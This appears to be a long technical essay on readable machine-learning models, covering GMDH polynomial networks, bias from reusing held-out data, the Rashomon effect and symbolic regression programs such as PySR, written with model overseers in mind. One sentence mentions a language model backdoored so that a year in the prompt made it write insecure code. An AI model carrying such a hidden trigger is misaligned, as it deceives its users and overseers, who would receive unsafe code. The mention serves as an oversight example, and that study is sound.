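Some GMDH models are small without such measures. *Polynomial Neural Networks Learnt to Classify EEG Signals* illustrates the method with a network that used three of its five available inputs and consisted of six short polynomials in three layers. If each polynomial has four coefficients, as in one version Schetinin describes, the network has 24 coefficients, or up to 48 terms when multiplied out. Schetinin's rules for real recordings of brain activity correctly classified 72 percent of patients at risk of sudden death, and distinguished normal segments from corrupted ones 96.5 percent of the time. Both results were slightly better than those of ordinary neural networks. Schetinin also cautions that GMDH often overfits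 when many of the inputs are irrelevant, although Ivakhnenko expected it to discard the harmful inputs in that situation.

### Other members of the family

Ivakhnenko counted about 20 versions of GMDH in 1971. Of these, the combinatorial algorithm, which has no layers, may produce the most readable models. It lists the possible terms, fits a polynomial for every subset of them, and uses the external criterion to choose among the polynomials. The result is a single short polynomial in the original inputs. But the number of subsets doubles with each additional term, and 25 terms give more than 33 million. Anastasakis and Mort put the algorithm's limit at 18 terms originally and at 23 to 25 after later improvements. Layered versions could handle as many as 120 inputs, and their final models could have up to 1,000 terms.

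Other researchers replaced the polynomials. For repeating processes, they used waves of the form a₀ + a₁ sin ωt + a₂ cos ωt. Japanese groups used fuzzy rules, if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. In networks with "active neurons", every part is itself a complete GMDH model, so a reader who examines one part finds another network. One branch uses almost no formulas. It searches the historical record for periods that resemble the present and bases its forecast on what happened next. A person can check the basis for the forecast by looking at those periods.

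Researchers disagreed over whether GMDH requires held-out data. The "revised GMDH" of Tamura and colleagues fits its polynomials to all the data and chooses among them with Akaike's information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients. This leaves more data for fitting, which matters when there are only a dozen points. Ivakhnenko refused to call such methods GMDH. Anastasakis and Mort quote his rule as "no external criterion, no GMDH", where an external criterion is one computed on held-out data.

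Their review also contains a warning that applies to every version that selects by average error. A variable that has a large effect in rare cases may barely change the average, so GMDH can eliminate it as noise. This may be tolerable for someone forecasting river flows, but an overseer is often looking for such a variable, like the year in the prompt that switched a language model to writing insecure code.

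### GMDH as early deep learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, regards this work as the beginning of deep learning. His *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) credits Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa with the first general, working learning algorithm for deep multilayer perceptrons, in 1965, though Oh and Pedrycz date GMDH itself to the late 1960s. Schmidhuber adds that the 1971 paper described a network with eight layers, but the British model that Ivakhnenko selected has six. His earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), lists Ivakhnenko's work both among the methods that grow networks layer by layer and among those that prune units.

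The description is fair if deep learning means learning several layers of nonlinear units from data. But unlike today's networks, GMDH fits one layer, freezes it and moves on to the next. Schmidhuber contrasts this with Shun-ichi Amari's 1967 proposal to train all the layers together by stochastic gradient descent, which is much closer to present practice.

The difference limits what GMDH can find. Suppose that y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, where each input is −1 or +1 at random. Three small polynomials can represent this exactly: one multiplies x₁ by x₂, another multiplies x₃ by x₄, and the third multiplies the results. But y is equally likely to be −1 or +1 whatever x₁ and x₂ are, so x₁x₂ alone doesn't help predict it. Since GMDH fits every part to the final output, with plenty of data it will set all the coefficients in the first layer close to zero, leaving the second layer without useful inputs. Anastasakis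 and Mort report Ivakhnenko's assurance that the best model is never lost if each layer keeps as many parts as possible. That assurance fails here because the right parts never form. When all layers train together, a part can be useful to a later part without predicting the output itself.

So the property that gives each intermediate quantity a clear meaning also rules out many useful quantities. In a deep network, a unit may detect an edge in an image many layers before the network identifies what the image shows. GMDH would keep an edge detector only if edges by themselves helped to predict the answer.

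Direct comparisons of accuracy between GMDH and neural networks are old and inconclusive. Anastasakis and Mort cite one researcher who found GMDH better on linear systems and neural networks better on nonlinear ones, and two others who found GMDH better on nonlinear systems. Anastasakis and Mort see no clear winner, and they remark that GMDH was developed mainly for "small and modest problems".

### Present uses

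GMDH is still used, mostly in engineering and environmental science. Papers from 2025 apply it to the voltage gain of power converters, a drought index for the driest parts of Iran, and the density of drilling mud. *The Modified Group Method of Data Handling Adaptation* (Pavlov, Lishchuk and colleagues, 2026) comes from Kyiv, where the method began, and adapts it to regression problems with strong random noise.

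*A Novel Gain Modeling Technique for LLC Resonant Converters* (2025) combines GMDH with deep learning. According to the paper, GMDH is useful because it produces an algebraic equation that is much less complex than an ordinary neural network, but it needs a large quantity of data to produce a model that is both accurate and simple. Ivakhnenko, by contrast, had claimed that large data sets were unnecessary for equations of any complexity.

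Some researchers still use GMDH to find out which variables matter. In *GMDH-Guided Variable Prioritization in PAGE Block Growth of PEO-b-PAGE*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used it to rank six reaction conditions by how much they help a polymer grow long chains. Their network had three layers of ten polynomials, with 180 coefficients in total, but they had data from only nine experiments. They split the data at random 100 times, and temperature was the condition selected most consistently, which agreed with what they saw in the laboratory. They don't claim that the model would predict new experiments. Nobody has to read the polynomials when GMDH is used this way, because the finding is which variable remains.

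There appears to be no published test of GMDH on a large language or image task. It has been used on small image tasks. For example, *Deep feedback GMDH-type neural network and its application to medical image analysis* (2017) applies it to brain scans. For larger tasks, the small number of inputs to each polynomial is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. For a picture of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the first layer would need 306,936 polynomials, one for each pair of pixels. A modern computer can fit these quickly, but each would have to predict the digit from the brightness of two pixels, and later layers could use only the best of those predictions. Text presents a further problem because the standard algorithm builds an equation for a single output, so a language model made this way would need a separate network for each of many thousands of tokens.

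## Choosing parts by held-out data

GMDH discards a part when other parts predict held-out data better. The second premise of the argument for readable models is that this selection leaves only the parts the model needs. The premise can fail when there are few held-out examples, because a useless part may fit them by chance. Even when the selection works perfectly, a reader may not be able to use the parts that predict best.

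### Two ways to score a candidate

Divide the data into halves A and B. Let f be a candidate polynomial with its coefficients fitted to A, and let g be the same polynomial fitted to B. GMDH researchers use the name regularity for the score in Ivakhnenko's basic algorithm:

regularity = Σ (y − f(x))², summed over the examples in B.

A symmetric version adds the error of g on A. The other main criterion, known as consistency or minimum bias, compares the two fitted polynomials with each other:

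consistency = Σ (f(x) − g(x))², summed over all the examples.

Schetinin and Kostunin write in *Self-Organization of the Neuron Collective of Optimal Complexity* that the true function would not depend on which half of the data the modeller used. Such independence may be the better criterion for a reader, because coefficients that change with the choice of data can't be facts about the system.

But the true output y doesn't appear in the consistency formula. A model that always answers zero has no parameters to fit, so it gets a perfect score even though its predictions are useless. Anastasakis and Mort report a milder form of the problem. The GMDH theorist Stepashko found that consistency criteria favour oversimplified models and that several models can share the lowest score. One of Stepashko's remedies is to keep every model whose consistency score is less than ten times the minimum, then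 choose among them by regularity.

### Why held-out error falls and then rises

Suppose that y is a true function of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². A modeller fits p coefficients to n training examples by least squares. Let M be the misfit, the mean-square gap that would remain between the true function and the best model of this form. On average,

training error = M + σ² − σ²p/n,

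error on new data = M + σ² + σ²p/n.

The second line is exact for new measurements at the same inputs, and roughly right for other inputs if n is much larger than p. Each added part lowers the misfit M or leaves it unchanged, so the training error keeps falling. The error on new data falls only while each new coefficient lowers M by more than σ²/n, and after that it rises.

The amount of data therefore affects which parts a model "needs". With a noise variance of 1, a coefficient is worth keeping if it lowers the misfit by 0.01 when there are 100 training examples, or by one millionth when there are a million. This matches the theory that Anastasakis and Mort review, in which more noise moves the minimum of the regularity criterion towards simpler models, and with unlimited data the criterion has no clear minimum. Choosing parts by held-out error can keep a model small when data are scarce,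 but for something as complicated as language, with billions of examples, it would probably keep an enormous number of parts.

The curve is also bumpy in practice, so a search may stop at a dip that isn't the true minimum. Schetinin and Kostunin stop adding layers as soon as a new one improves the criterion by no more than a small amount δ. They concede that with noisy inputs this rule typically selects a worse function than the one they want. They also found that the finished structure depends on δ, how they divided the data, the form of the criterion and the number of candidates they kept.

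### The best of 91

With 14 inputs, a GMDH layer compares 91 polynomials. Suppose they are all equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors, and there are three held-out points. Each candidate's summed squared error, divided by the true error variance, then follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 3. The chance that it falls below a small number x is about 0.27 × x^1.5, so the lowest of the 91 has an expected value of about 0.11. The winner's measured squared error is therefore about 0.11/3, or roughly 4 percent, of its true value, and its typical error looks about a fifth of its true size.

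With more held-out data, the winner's measured error understates its true error by less. Its measured squared error would be a little under half the true value with 30 points, just over two thirds with 100, and about 89 percent with 1,000.

Real candidates are not independent. Each input appears in 13 of the 91 pairs, and all the polynomials predict the same output, so their errors tend to be large on the same examples. If the 91 behaved like ten independent candidates, the one with the lowest error on three held-out points would have a measured error about 17 percent of its true error. If they were identical, selection would introduce no bias. When one candidate is far better than the rest, it will usually be selected for its accuracy rather than by luck.

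### Using the same data in every layer

The basic algorithm reuses the same held-out points to select polynomials in every layer and to decide when to stop. The second layer's inputs are polynomials that did well on those points partly by luck, and choosing the combinations that score best on the same points favors luck again. Ivakhnenko's model of the British economy had six layers of 91 candidates, or 546 in total. If all 546 were independent and equally good, the winner's measured squared error would be about 1 percent of its true squared error.

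A large held-out set does not always prevent this. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random variables each and labelled each example by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. They used half the examples for training and held out the rest. Then they kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About 500 variables pass this test by chance. A classifier that added up 500 selected variables, each with the sign of its correlation, scored over 63 percent on the held-out half.

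Small chance correlations add up. After selection, the variables have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels. One such variable would be right only 50.6 percent of the time, but 500 of them together reach 63 percent. A GMDH layer likewise combines parts that have each passed a test on held-out data.

Dwork and colleagues list several uses of held-out data that can cause the problem, including choosing variables, generating the building blocks of a larger model and deciding when to stop. GMDH does all of these with one held-out set. Its second-layer candidates depend on which candidates were selected in the first layer, so the modeller can't simply correct for the number of candidates, as they could if every candidate had been fixed in advance.

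### Getting an honest estimate

The simplest remedy is a third data set. *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics* (2026), which fits equations to the movements of groups, uses one data set to fit the candidates, another to choose among them and a third to measure the accuracy of the chosen model. The procedure also removes candidates that can't reproduce the observed motion before it ranks the others, so it may return no model, whereas basic GMDH always returns its best polynomial, however bad. A third set keeps the selection from biasing the reported accuracy, but it doesn't improve the choice, and it uses up data that a modeller with a dozen observations can't spare.

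Cross-validation saves data by using each portion in turn as the held-out set. Dwork and colleagues warn that this alone would not have fixed their experiment, because they would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to judge the classifier. To avoid this, the modeller has to repeat the whole selection inside each round. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, shows how to do this with nested cross-validation. Its example program ranks the variables again in every round, using only that round's training data, and predicts the outer held-out portion once.

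Five rounds of nested cross-validation may select five different structures. The accuracy estimate describes the procedure that produced them, so it can't be used to decide which of the five to read.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable held-out set. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. A query is any score between 0 and 1 that the analyst can average over examples, such as whether a model classified an example correctly.

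1. Compute the average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the averages are close.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus random noise, and deduct one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

For a fixed budget, the held-out data needed for a given accuracy grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so an analyst can test very many candidates. But each query that reveals overfitting uses up part of the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the method can handle only a number of bad hypotheses proportional to the square of the held-out set's size. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 percent. In a second experiment, where 20 variables carried information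 about the label, the analyst's program still found a good classifier. This scheme would suit GMDH when each six-coefficient polynomial has thousands of training examples. With only ten examples each, many of the polynomials would overfit and soon use up the budget.

With enough held-out data, even the unguarded algorithm is safe from false accuracy. If each of five layers keeps 14 of its 91 candidates and the sixth picks one, there are at most about 10⁸² possible final models. If each example's score lies between 0 and 1, about 39,000 held-out examples are enough to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that every model's held-out score is within 0.05 of its true value. False accuracy is therefore mainly a danger with small data sets, and people have mostly used GMDH on those.

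### Many models that predict equally well

An honest score may still leave the choice of model close to arbitrary. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class F whose training loss L is within θ of the best:

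{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }.

Suppose two polynomials have independent, normal errors, and the true squared error of one is 1 percent higher than the other's. The worse polynomial will have the lower held-out error 48 percent of the time on 100 points, and still 31 percent of the time on 10,000. If the two use different inputs, a slightly different sample could give the reader a different account of the system. In GMDH, a change in the first layer also changes which candidates exist in the second.

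People disagree about how to divide the data. Anastasakis and Mort advise that both sets should have similar properties and cover the system's whole operating range, while Ivakhnenko wanted them to be as different as possible so that the criterion would have a deeper minimum.

Readability doesn't affect the score. If a polynomial with 500 terms has a held-out error of 0.999 and one with five terms has an error of 1, the criterion selects the longer one. Symbolic regression programs usually penalise length as well as error, but the standard GMDH criteria don't. Some versions let people overrule the selection. In one that Anastasakis and Mort describe, experts name variables that the algorithm may never eliminate. An overseer could use this to protect an input that matters only in rare cases, but only if they already suspected that it mattered.

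### The case for expecting a simple model

The Rashomon effect also supports an argument for readable models. If very many models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin (2025) uses this argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* to challenge Breiman's view that accuracy generally requires complexity.

The formal version assumes that every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it. If the set of good models is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ around some complex model, then that simple model lies inside the ball and is good too. Rudin gives the example of a ball of polynomials, which may include some of lower degree.

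Noise makes this situation more likely. Complex models generalise worse on noisy data, which pushes the modeller towards a simpler class, and noise also makes more of the models in that class look about equally good. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard learning methods as a simple test. If the methods perform alike without overfitting, the set of good models may be large, and it may be worth searching for a readable one.

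They also studied 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In every case, training error fell as complexity grew and then levelled off, after which good models made up a shrinking share of the class. The complexity at which the error levelled off was often a good choice. This supports the idea that accuracy on such data often stops improving at a modest model size.

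Finding the simple model is a separate problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. GMDH chooses parts by their held-out error at each layer rather than searching the Rashomon set for its simplest member, so it may miss the simple model.

Like Rudin's earlier claim about accuracy, the argument is mainly about tabular data. It also requires noisy outcomes, and the models Rudin has in mind fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Rudin classes vision and language as non-noisy problems, where complex neural networks dominate. But Rudin defines a problem as noisy if the output is random given the input, and predicting the next word of a text fits that definition, because even a perfect reader often couldn't know it. Large networks are still far better at this task than any model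 that fits on a sheet of paper. The likelier obstacle is the argument's other condition, that a very simple class of models can approximate the complex ones, because no such class comes close to approximating large networks.

A model does not have to be small to be more readable than competing models. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters under readability constraints. On average, its benchmark performance came within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They designed and trained the model to be readable, without relying on short formulas.

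### Seventy-five million pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. The small language models of Alves and Vicente hold 384 numbers, or channels, per token position, which form 384 × 383/2 = 73,536 pairs. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 12,288 channels, which form 75,491,328 pairs. GMDH fits six coefficients for each pair, so one layer at GPT-3's size would have to fit about 450 million coefficients for a single output before it discarded any pairs.

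Selection bias grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. With 91 equally good, independent candidates, about 1,150 held-out points are enough for the winner's measured squared error to be 90 percent of its true value. With 75 million candidates, about 6,000 points are enough, which is tiny for a language dataset. Near-ties are a worse problem for the reader, because a pool of 75 million may contain thousands of candidates that predict almost equally well, with no good reason to read one and ignore the others.

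Modellers can avoid testing every pair by screening the inputs first, usually by keeping those that correlate most strongly with the output. Keeping 100 of 12,288 channels leaves 4,950 pairs, less than a hundredth of a percent of the original number. But the screen can drop two channels that matter only through their product, which GMDH would have found by testing the pair. Anastasakis and Mort mention a screen that fits a polynomial to each input separately, which detects curved relationships but could also miss such a product. After screening, a modeller can claim only to have tested all pairs of the surviving inputs. If the screen used the held-out data, the held-out score is also no longer independent of the choice of inputs.

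Another option is to test a random sample of pairs. Ivakhnenko and colleagues did this in 1972 to raise the number of inputs their program could handle from 80 to 120. Random sampling works well when many pairs are interchangeable. With 300 draws, the chance of finding at least one of the best 1 percent is 95 percent, however many pairs there are. If only one pair will do, 73,536 draws from GPT-3's pairs would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Each run may also produce a different structure.

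A penalty on complexity can replace the held-out set altogether, as in the revised GMDH. One that Anastasakis and Mort list, the predicted squared error, is

training error + 2σ²p/n.

The added term is exactly the average gap between the two error formulas given earlier, so the criterion estimates the error on new data for a single model fixed in advance. But the modeller has to know or estimate the noise, which is one of Ivakhnenko's objections to such criteria. Also, p is only the number of coefficients in the model being scored and does not reflect how many other models the search tried, so the best of 91 models still appears more accurate than it is.

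Modern networks more often use a sparsity penalty. Training minimises

loss + λ Σ |w|,

where the sum runs over all the weights and λ sets the price of keeping them. This pushes many weights to zero or close to it, and the modeller then deletes those connections. Unlike GMDH, the network can keep a part that helps only in combination with others. The penalty also favours small models directly, as held-out error does not. But nobody has tested each deleted part on held-out data. Held-out data usually come in only when the modeller compares a few values of λ. Like selection by average error, the penalty can remove a part that matters in rare cases. If a connection helps with one input in a million, deleting it hardly changes the average loss, whereas keeping it adds λ|w| to the total throughout training.

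## Symbolic regression: searching for a formula

GMDH chooses among polynomials, but it can't introduce a square root or a division, because the modeller fixes the form of every part in advance. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The user supplies building blocks, such as addition, division, sines, constants and the input variables, and a program looks for a combination that fits the data. Of the four families, this one is most directly aimed at producing a whole model that a person can read.

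### Breeding formulas

Most programs store a formula as a tree. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) gives the example (sin x₁ + x₂) × x₃/x₁, whose tree has eight nodes. Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza developed from the late 1980s, evolves such trees. A mutation changes part of a tree, for instance by replacing x₂ with a constant or the sine with a square root. A crossover moves a branch, such as sin x₁ + x₂, from one tree to another.

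Cranmer's program PySR works roughly as follows.

1. Create several separate populations of small random formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from one population and compare their costs. The cost is the error on the data plus a small charge for every node.
3. Copy the cheapest formula, mutate the copy or cross it with another winner, and put the result in place of an older formula.
4. After many such rounds, simplify the formulas, for instance by turning (x + 2) + 3 into x + 5, and fit their constants with a standard optimiser.
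5. Copy some of the best formulas into the other populations and repeat.

Fitting the constants separately matters because a formula with the right structure and the wrong constants may predict badly. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct inner structure often gets no credit until the program has also found its constants. The optimiser can also get stuck. *Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026) analyses fitting 1/(x + a) to data from 1/x. Different data points pull a in opposite directions and these pulls partly cancel out, so an optimiser that follows the slope of the error gets little guidance towards the right value, zero.

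Genetic programming scores whole formulas, so a branch doesn't have to predict the output by itself, as a GMDH part does. It can therefore find the product of four random signs, x₁x₂x₃x₄, which GMDH can't build. But x₁x₂ alone earns no credit, so the search finds the full product only by chance. If each of the three operations can be +, − or ×, and each of the four leaves can be any of the four inputs, 1 in 288 trees of the right shape is correct. For a product of 20 inputs, the chance is about 1 in 50 million billion.

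### The best formula at each size

PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each size and lists those that beat every smaller one. This list is called the Pareto front. To help the user choose from it, PySR gives each formula a score, the drop in log loss per added unit of complexity:

score = (ln L₁ − ln L₂) / (c₂ − c₁),

where L₂ and c₂ are the error and size of the formula, and L₁ and c₁ are those of the next smaller formula on the list. Size is normally the number of nodes.

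Take the five spring measurements from the first section, and let the program use only addition, multiplication and at most five nodes. With x as the weight in kilograms, the front is:

| Nodes | Formula | Mean-square error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.02 | 7.94 | – |
| 3 | 2.004x | 0.0219 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 0.05 + 1.99x | 0.0214 | 0.01 |

The second formula cuts the error by a factor of 363 with two extra nodes, so its score is ln(363)/2 = 2.95. The third adds two more nodes but cuts the error by only another 2 percent. By default, PySR chooses a formula based on both accuracy and complexity, according to its *Features and Options*. It ignores formulas whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the list, then picks the one with the highest score from the rest. Here it would pick 2.004x, which is almost exactly the spring's true law.

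The rule fails if the program is allowed to use 17 nodes and finds the fourth-degree polynomial. The polynomial's error on the five points is practically zero, and neither straight line has an error within 1.5 times that. PySR would reject both lines, even though the polynomial was wrong by more than 5 centimetres on the sixth weight. The program computes its scores on the same data it used for fitting, so a user still needs held-out data.

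*DeepPySR* (Chen, Vinsen and colleagues, 2026), an extension of PySR, instead multiplies a formula's accuracy by a factor that shrinks with every node. In one of its settings, ten extra nodes are worthwhile only if they raise the share of variation explained by at least about 5 percent of its value. The user still has to decide how much added accuracy justifies an extra node.

### Why the search is hard

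The longest formula in the AI Feynman benchmark, a collection of physics equations, has 40 nodes when written as a tree. A search has to find both the shape of the tree and the label for each node. Ibata and colleagues calculate that even if the shape were known, there would be about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label the nodes with the benchmark's operations and variables. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 4 million billion years to try them all.

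Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a formula search. The puzzle is to decide whether coins of given values can make an exact amount, with each coin used as often as needed. If the coins are worth 6, 10 and 15, the matching data set has a single example, in which x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15 and y is the amount, and formulas may use only addition. If y is 31, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has zero error. If y is 29, no formula does, because no combination of the coins makes 29. A program that could always find the best formula quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

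*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph (2024)* finds this proof limited and offers another, based on the problem of connecting points in a network with the smallest total edge weight. Neither proof shows much about how hard a typical search is. If the search allowed multiplication and fitted constants, (31/6)x₁ would fit the single example perfectly, as would infinitely many other formulas. Real data sets also tend to have structure that a program can use.

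Ibata and colleagues look for ways to split a problem into smaller ones. If a function of two inputs is really a sum, g(x₁) + h(x₂), then

∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

everywhere, meaning that the effect of one input doesn't depend on the other. Their program trains a neural network on the data and checks its derivatives for this and similar patterns. For the equation μ√(Bₓ² + B_y² + B_z²), it first separates μ from the rest, then finds that the other three inputs matter only through the sum of their squares. This leaves two problems with one variable each. The method recovered all 120 equations in the benchmark exactly from noise-free data, the first to do so. The network serves only as scaffolding and doesn't appear in the final formula.

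### Coping with many inputs

Each new input adds a possible label for every leaf of the tree. For a tree with ten leaves that hold variables, going from 5 inputs to 125 multiplies the number of labellings by 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴.

Other programs avoid trees and select terms from a fixed library, but the library also grows. Ravi Kumar and Sumitra (2026), in *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, count the terms in a library with F basic functions, d inputs and all pairwise products:

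Fd + F²d(d − 1)/2.

With their eight functions, two inputs give 80 terms and 125 inputs give 497,000. The 784 pixels of a handwritten digit would give nearly 20 million, and the computation needed to select terms grows with the square of the number of terms.

Screening the inputs before the search can discard inputs that matter only in combination. DeepPySR instead starts with all the inputs and prunes them during the search. After a set number of iterations, it starts using a mutation that replaces a variable with a constant, and it applies this mutation increasingly often. A variable remains if the formulas that contain it keep outperforming the others.

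Chen and colleagues tested this on data from an Australian study that followed children into adulthood. The task was to predict body mass index at seven ages from 8 to 27, using 125 candidate inputs that included early body measurements, genetic scores and family circumstances. Averaged over the ages, DeepPySR's most accurate formulas explained 52 percent of the variation, compared with 37 percent for PySR and 40 percent for a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

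A shorter formula kept two uncommon inputs, the mother's asthma (19 percent of cases) and the father's bereavement (2 percent), which had ranked as negligible under standard methods. The two terms may be there by chance, because the researchers had no separate test set and searched 27 settings of their program using the same cross-validation that produced the reported accuracy. If the terms are real, keeping them would help overseers, who often care about rare conditions.

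DeepPySR also searches in layers. It first looks for a short formula for the output, then treats each variable in that formula as a new target and looks for a formula for it in terms of other inputs. It then substitutes the results into the first formula. Layering makes the search easier, but the result may be harder to read because the combined formula can be much longer than the 40-node limit on each search.

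Language models can replace some of the random changes in genetic programming with educated guesses. *GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains two small language models to do this. One receives the data and a formula with a symbol blanked out, and predicts which symbol would improve the fit. The other chooses which branches two formulas should swap. The paper reports a 33 percent gain in search efficiency. Other programs, such as LLM-SR, prompt a large language model to propose whole equations and then fit the constants numerically. A large language model can use scientific knowledge and the meanings of the variables, which ordinary genetic programming ignores.

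### Fitting the data and finding the formula

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicArena*, gathered 664 tasks with known formulas from eight sources. They selected 50 tasks on which methods get scores similar to their scores on the full set, then ran 15 methods three times on each, for up to three hours per run. The methods used default or recommended settings where these existed.

The score for fit is logarithmic. A method that always predicts the average output gets about 14 out of 100, and one whose squared error is a trillionth of the output's variance gets 100. For the formula score, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 judged whether each result was equivalent to the true formula. An equivalent formula gets 100, and any other gets up to 50, depending on how closely it resembles the true one. The stability score measures how well the three runs agree.

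| Method | How it searches | Fit | Formula | Formula, 1% noise | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | explores promising branches of a search tree | 77.9 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 23.3 |
| PySR | genetic programming | 70.3 | 44.6 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| FePySR | PySR with extra features from a neural network | 59.8 | 48.1 | 35.8 | 46.5 |
| LLM-SR | equations proposed by a language model | 42.6 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 17.7 |
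| DSO | a neural network trained to write formulas | 38.6 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 31.9 |

iMCTS has the best fit, but its formula score is lower than that of DSO, whose fit is half as good. FePySR has the highest formula score of all 15 methods. A correct formula scores 100, so a method's average score can't be lower than the percentage of runs in which it found the true formula. Even FePySR therefore found the true formula in fewer than half of its runs.

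Strict judging makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. In one run the true formula was sin x₁ + sin x₂², and PySR returned the same formula plus 0.0000000117, a constant too small to mislead any reader. The evaluator marked the result as not equivalent, and it scored 49.

Real measurements contain noise, which hurts most methods. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 percent noise to the training outputs, PySR's formula score fell by 14 points and its stability score fell from 31 to 6. A scientist who runs PySR twice on noisy data may well get two different formulas.

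Another problem with programs that use language models is that the model may simply recall a famous equation. The 239 tasks in *LLM-SRBench (2025)* make recall harder. In 111 of them, the program has to find a known law in an unfamiliar arrangement, as if the law of gravitation were solved for distance instead of force. The other 128 mix familiar terms with invented ones, as in −0.88A² + 0.88 sin √A, a formula for a chemical reaction that Zhang and colleagues include among their 50 tasks. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization (2026)*, each task comes with a short scientific description of the variables as well as the data.

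The best result in the original tests, from April 2025, was 31 percent, but language models have improved a lot since then. The LLM-SR runs in SymbolicArena are also a poor guide to what is possible now, because they used a Llama model much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

### Is the wrong formula any use?

A formula that merely fits the data can be worse than no formula for a scientist looking for a law. For example, x − x³/6 stays within 0.01 of sin x between −1 and 1, but at x = 5 it gives −15.8, while sin x is −0.96. Garmaev and colleagues therefore test formulas on inputs outside the training range and take a low error there as a sign that the program has found the true form. They consider this more reliable than checking for an exact match, because many different formulas can fit the same data and software can't always determine whether two formulas are equivalent.

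An overseer may have less need for the true formula. If the formula is itself the model in use, people can read what it will do whether or not it describes the world correctly. Anyone can see that x − x³/6 falls without limit as x grows, and can forbid its use beyond 1. (This doesn't apply to a formula that only imitates a neural network.)

In *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations*, Panja, Younes and Chakraborty (2026) used symbolic regression to search for formulas that predict the next value of a series from its past values. They used simulated data from 132 chaotic systems, weekly dengue cases in San Juan, and sea temperatures in the Pacific. For predictions one step ahead, the formulas were about as accurate as standard methods, including deep networks. Most of the formulas are not the systems' true equations, which usually involve variables that the program wasn't given.

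This defence of wrong formulas works only if people can tell what the formula will do. One of DeepPySR's formulas, for students' final mathematics grades, does well here. It gives the previous term's grade if

absences + sin(…) + 0.66 > 0,

and zero otherwise. The expression inside the sine is a tangle of study time, travel time and other variables, but a sine never goes below −1. So a reader can be sure that any student with at least one absence will get the previous term's grade as the prediction.

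DeepPySR's formula for stroke risk has only 27 nodes and is far harder to follow. For patients whose type of work has a code number above zero, it is

sin((sin(3.14h) + sin(3.14r))^0.25 + sin(0.02a − sin(31.44a))),

where h stands for hypertension, r for urban or rural residence and a for age. Chen and colleagues say that it matches a known interaction between occupational, vascular and demographic risks. But suppose that h is 0 or 1, the usual coding. Then sin(3.14h) is either 0 or about 0.0016, and the fourth root turns 0.0016 into 0.2. The entire effect of hypertension comes from the small difference between 3.14 and π. If the constant were exactly π, hypertension would have no effect. If it were 3.145, the formula could require the fourth root of a negative number. Since the printed constants have only two decimal places, a reader can't tell how large the effect is in the actual model.

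The age term is also misleading. For whole-number ages, sin(31.44a) is the same as sin(0.024a), which changes slowly over decades, even though the term appears to swing up and down five times a year.

Chen and colleagues call their heart disease formula "fully auditable" because every variable in it has a documented clinical rationale and the formula fits on a reference card. The formula contains sin(0.98 × cholesterol), which repeats every 6.4 milligrams per decilitre, a pattern with no clinical rationale. A user could prevent such terms by leaving sine out of the functions the search can use, though the resulting formula might be less accurate.

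### How far formula search reaches

The Australian study appears to have used the most inputs of any of these recent tests, at 125. The readable version of its formula used seven variables and 29 nodes, and explained 67 percent of the variation in body mass index at age 8 and 35 percent at age 27. On some smaller tables, formulas were less accurate than opaque models. For example, a neural network using 11 chemical measurements explained 46 percent of the variation in white wine quality, while DeepPySR's best formula explained 35 percent.

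None of SymbolicArena's eight sources contains image or text tasks. A single pixel carries little information about what an image shows, so a useful formula would probably need many of them. With 784 pixels to choose from, there are about 10²⁹ ways to fill ten leaves of a formula's tree. Text has to be converted to numbers before a formula can use it, and if a neural network did the conversion, that step would be unreadable.

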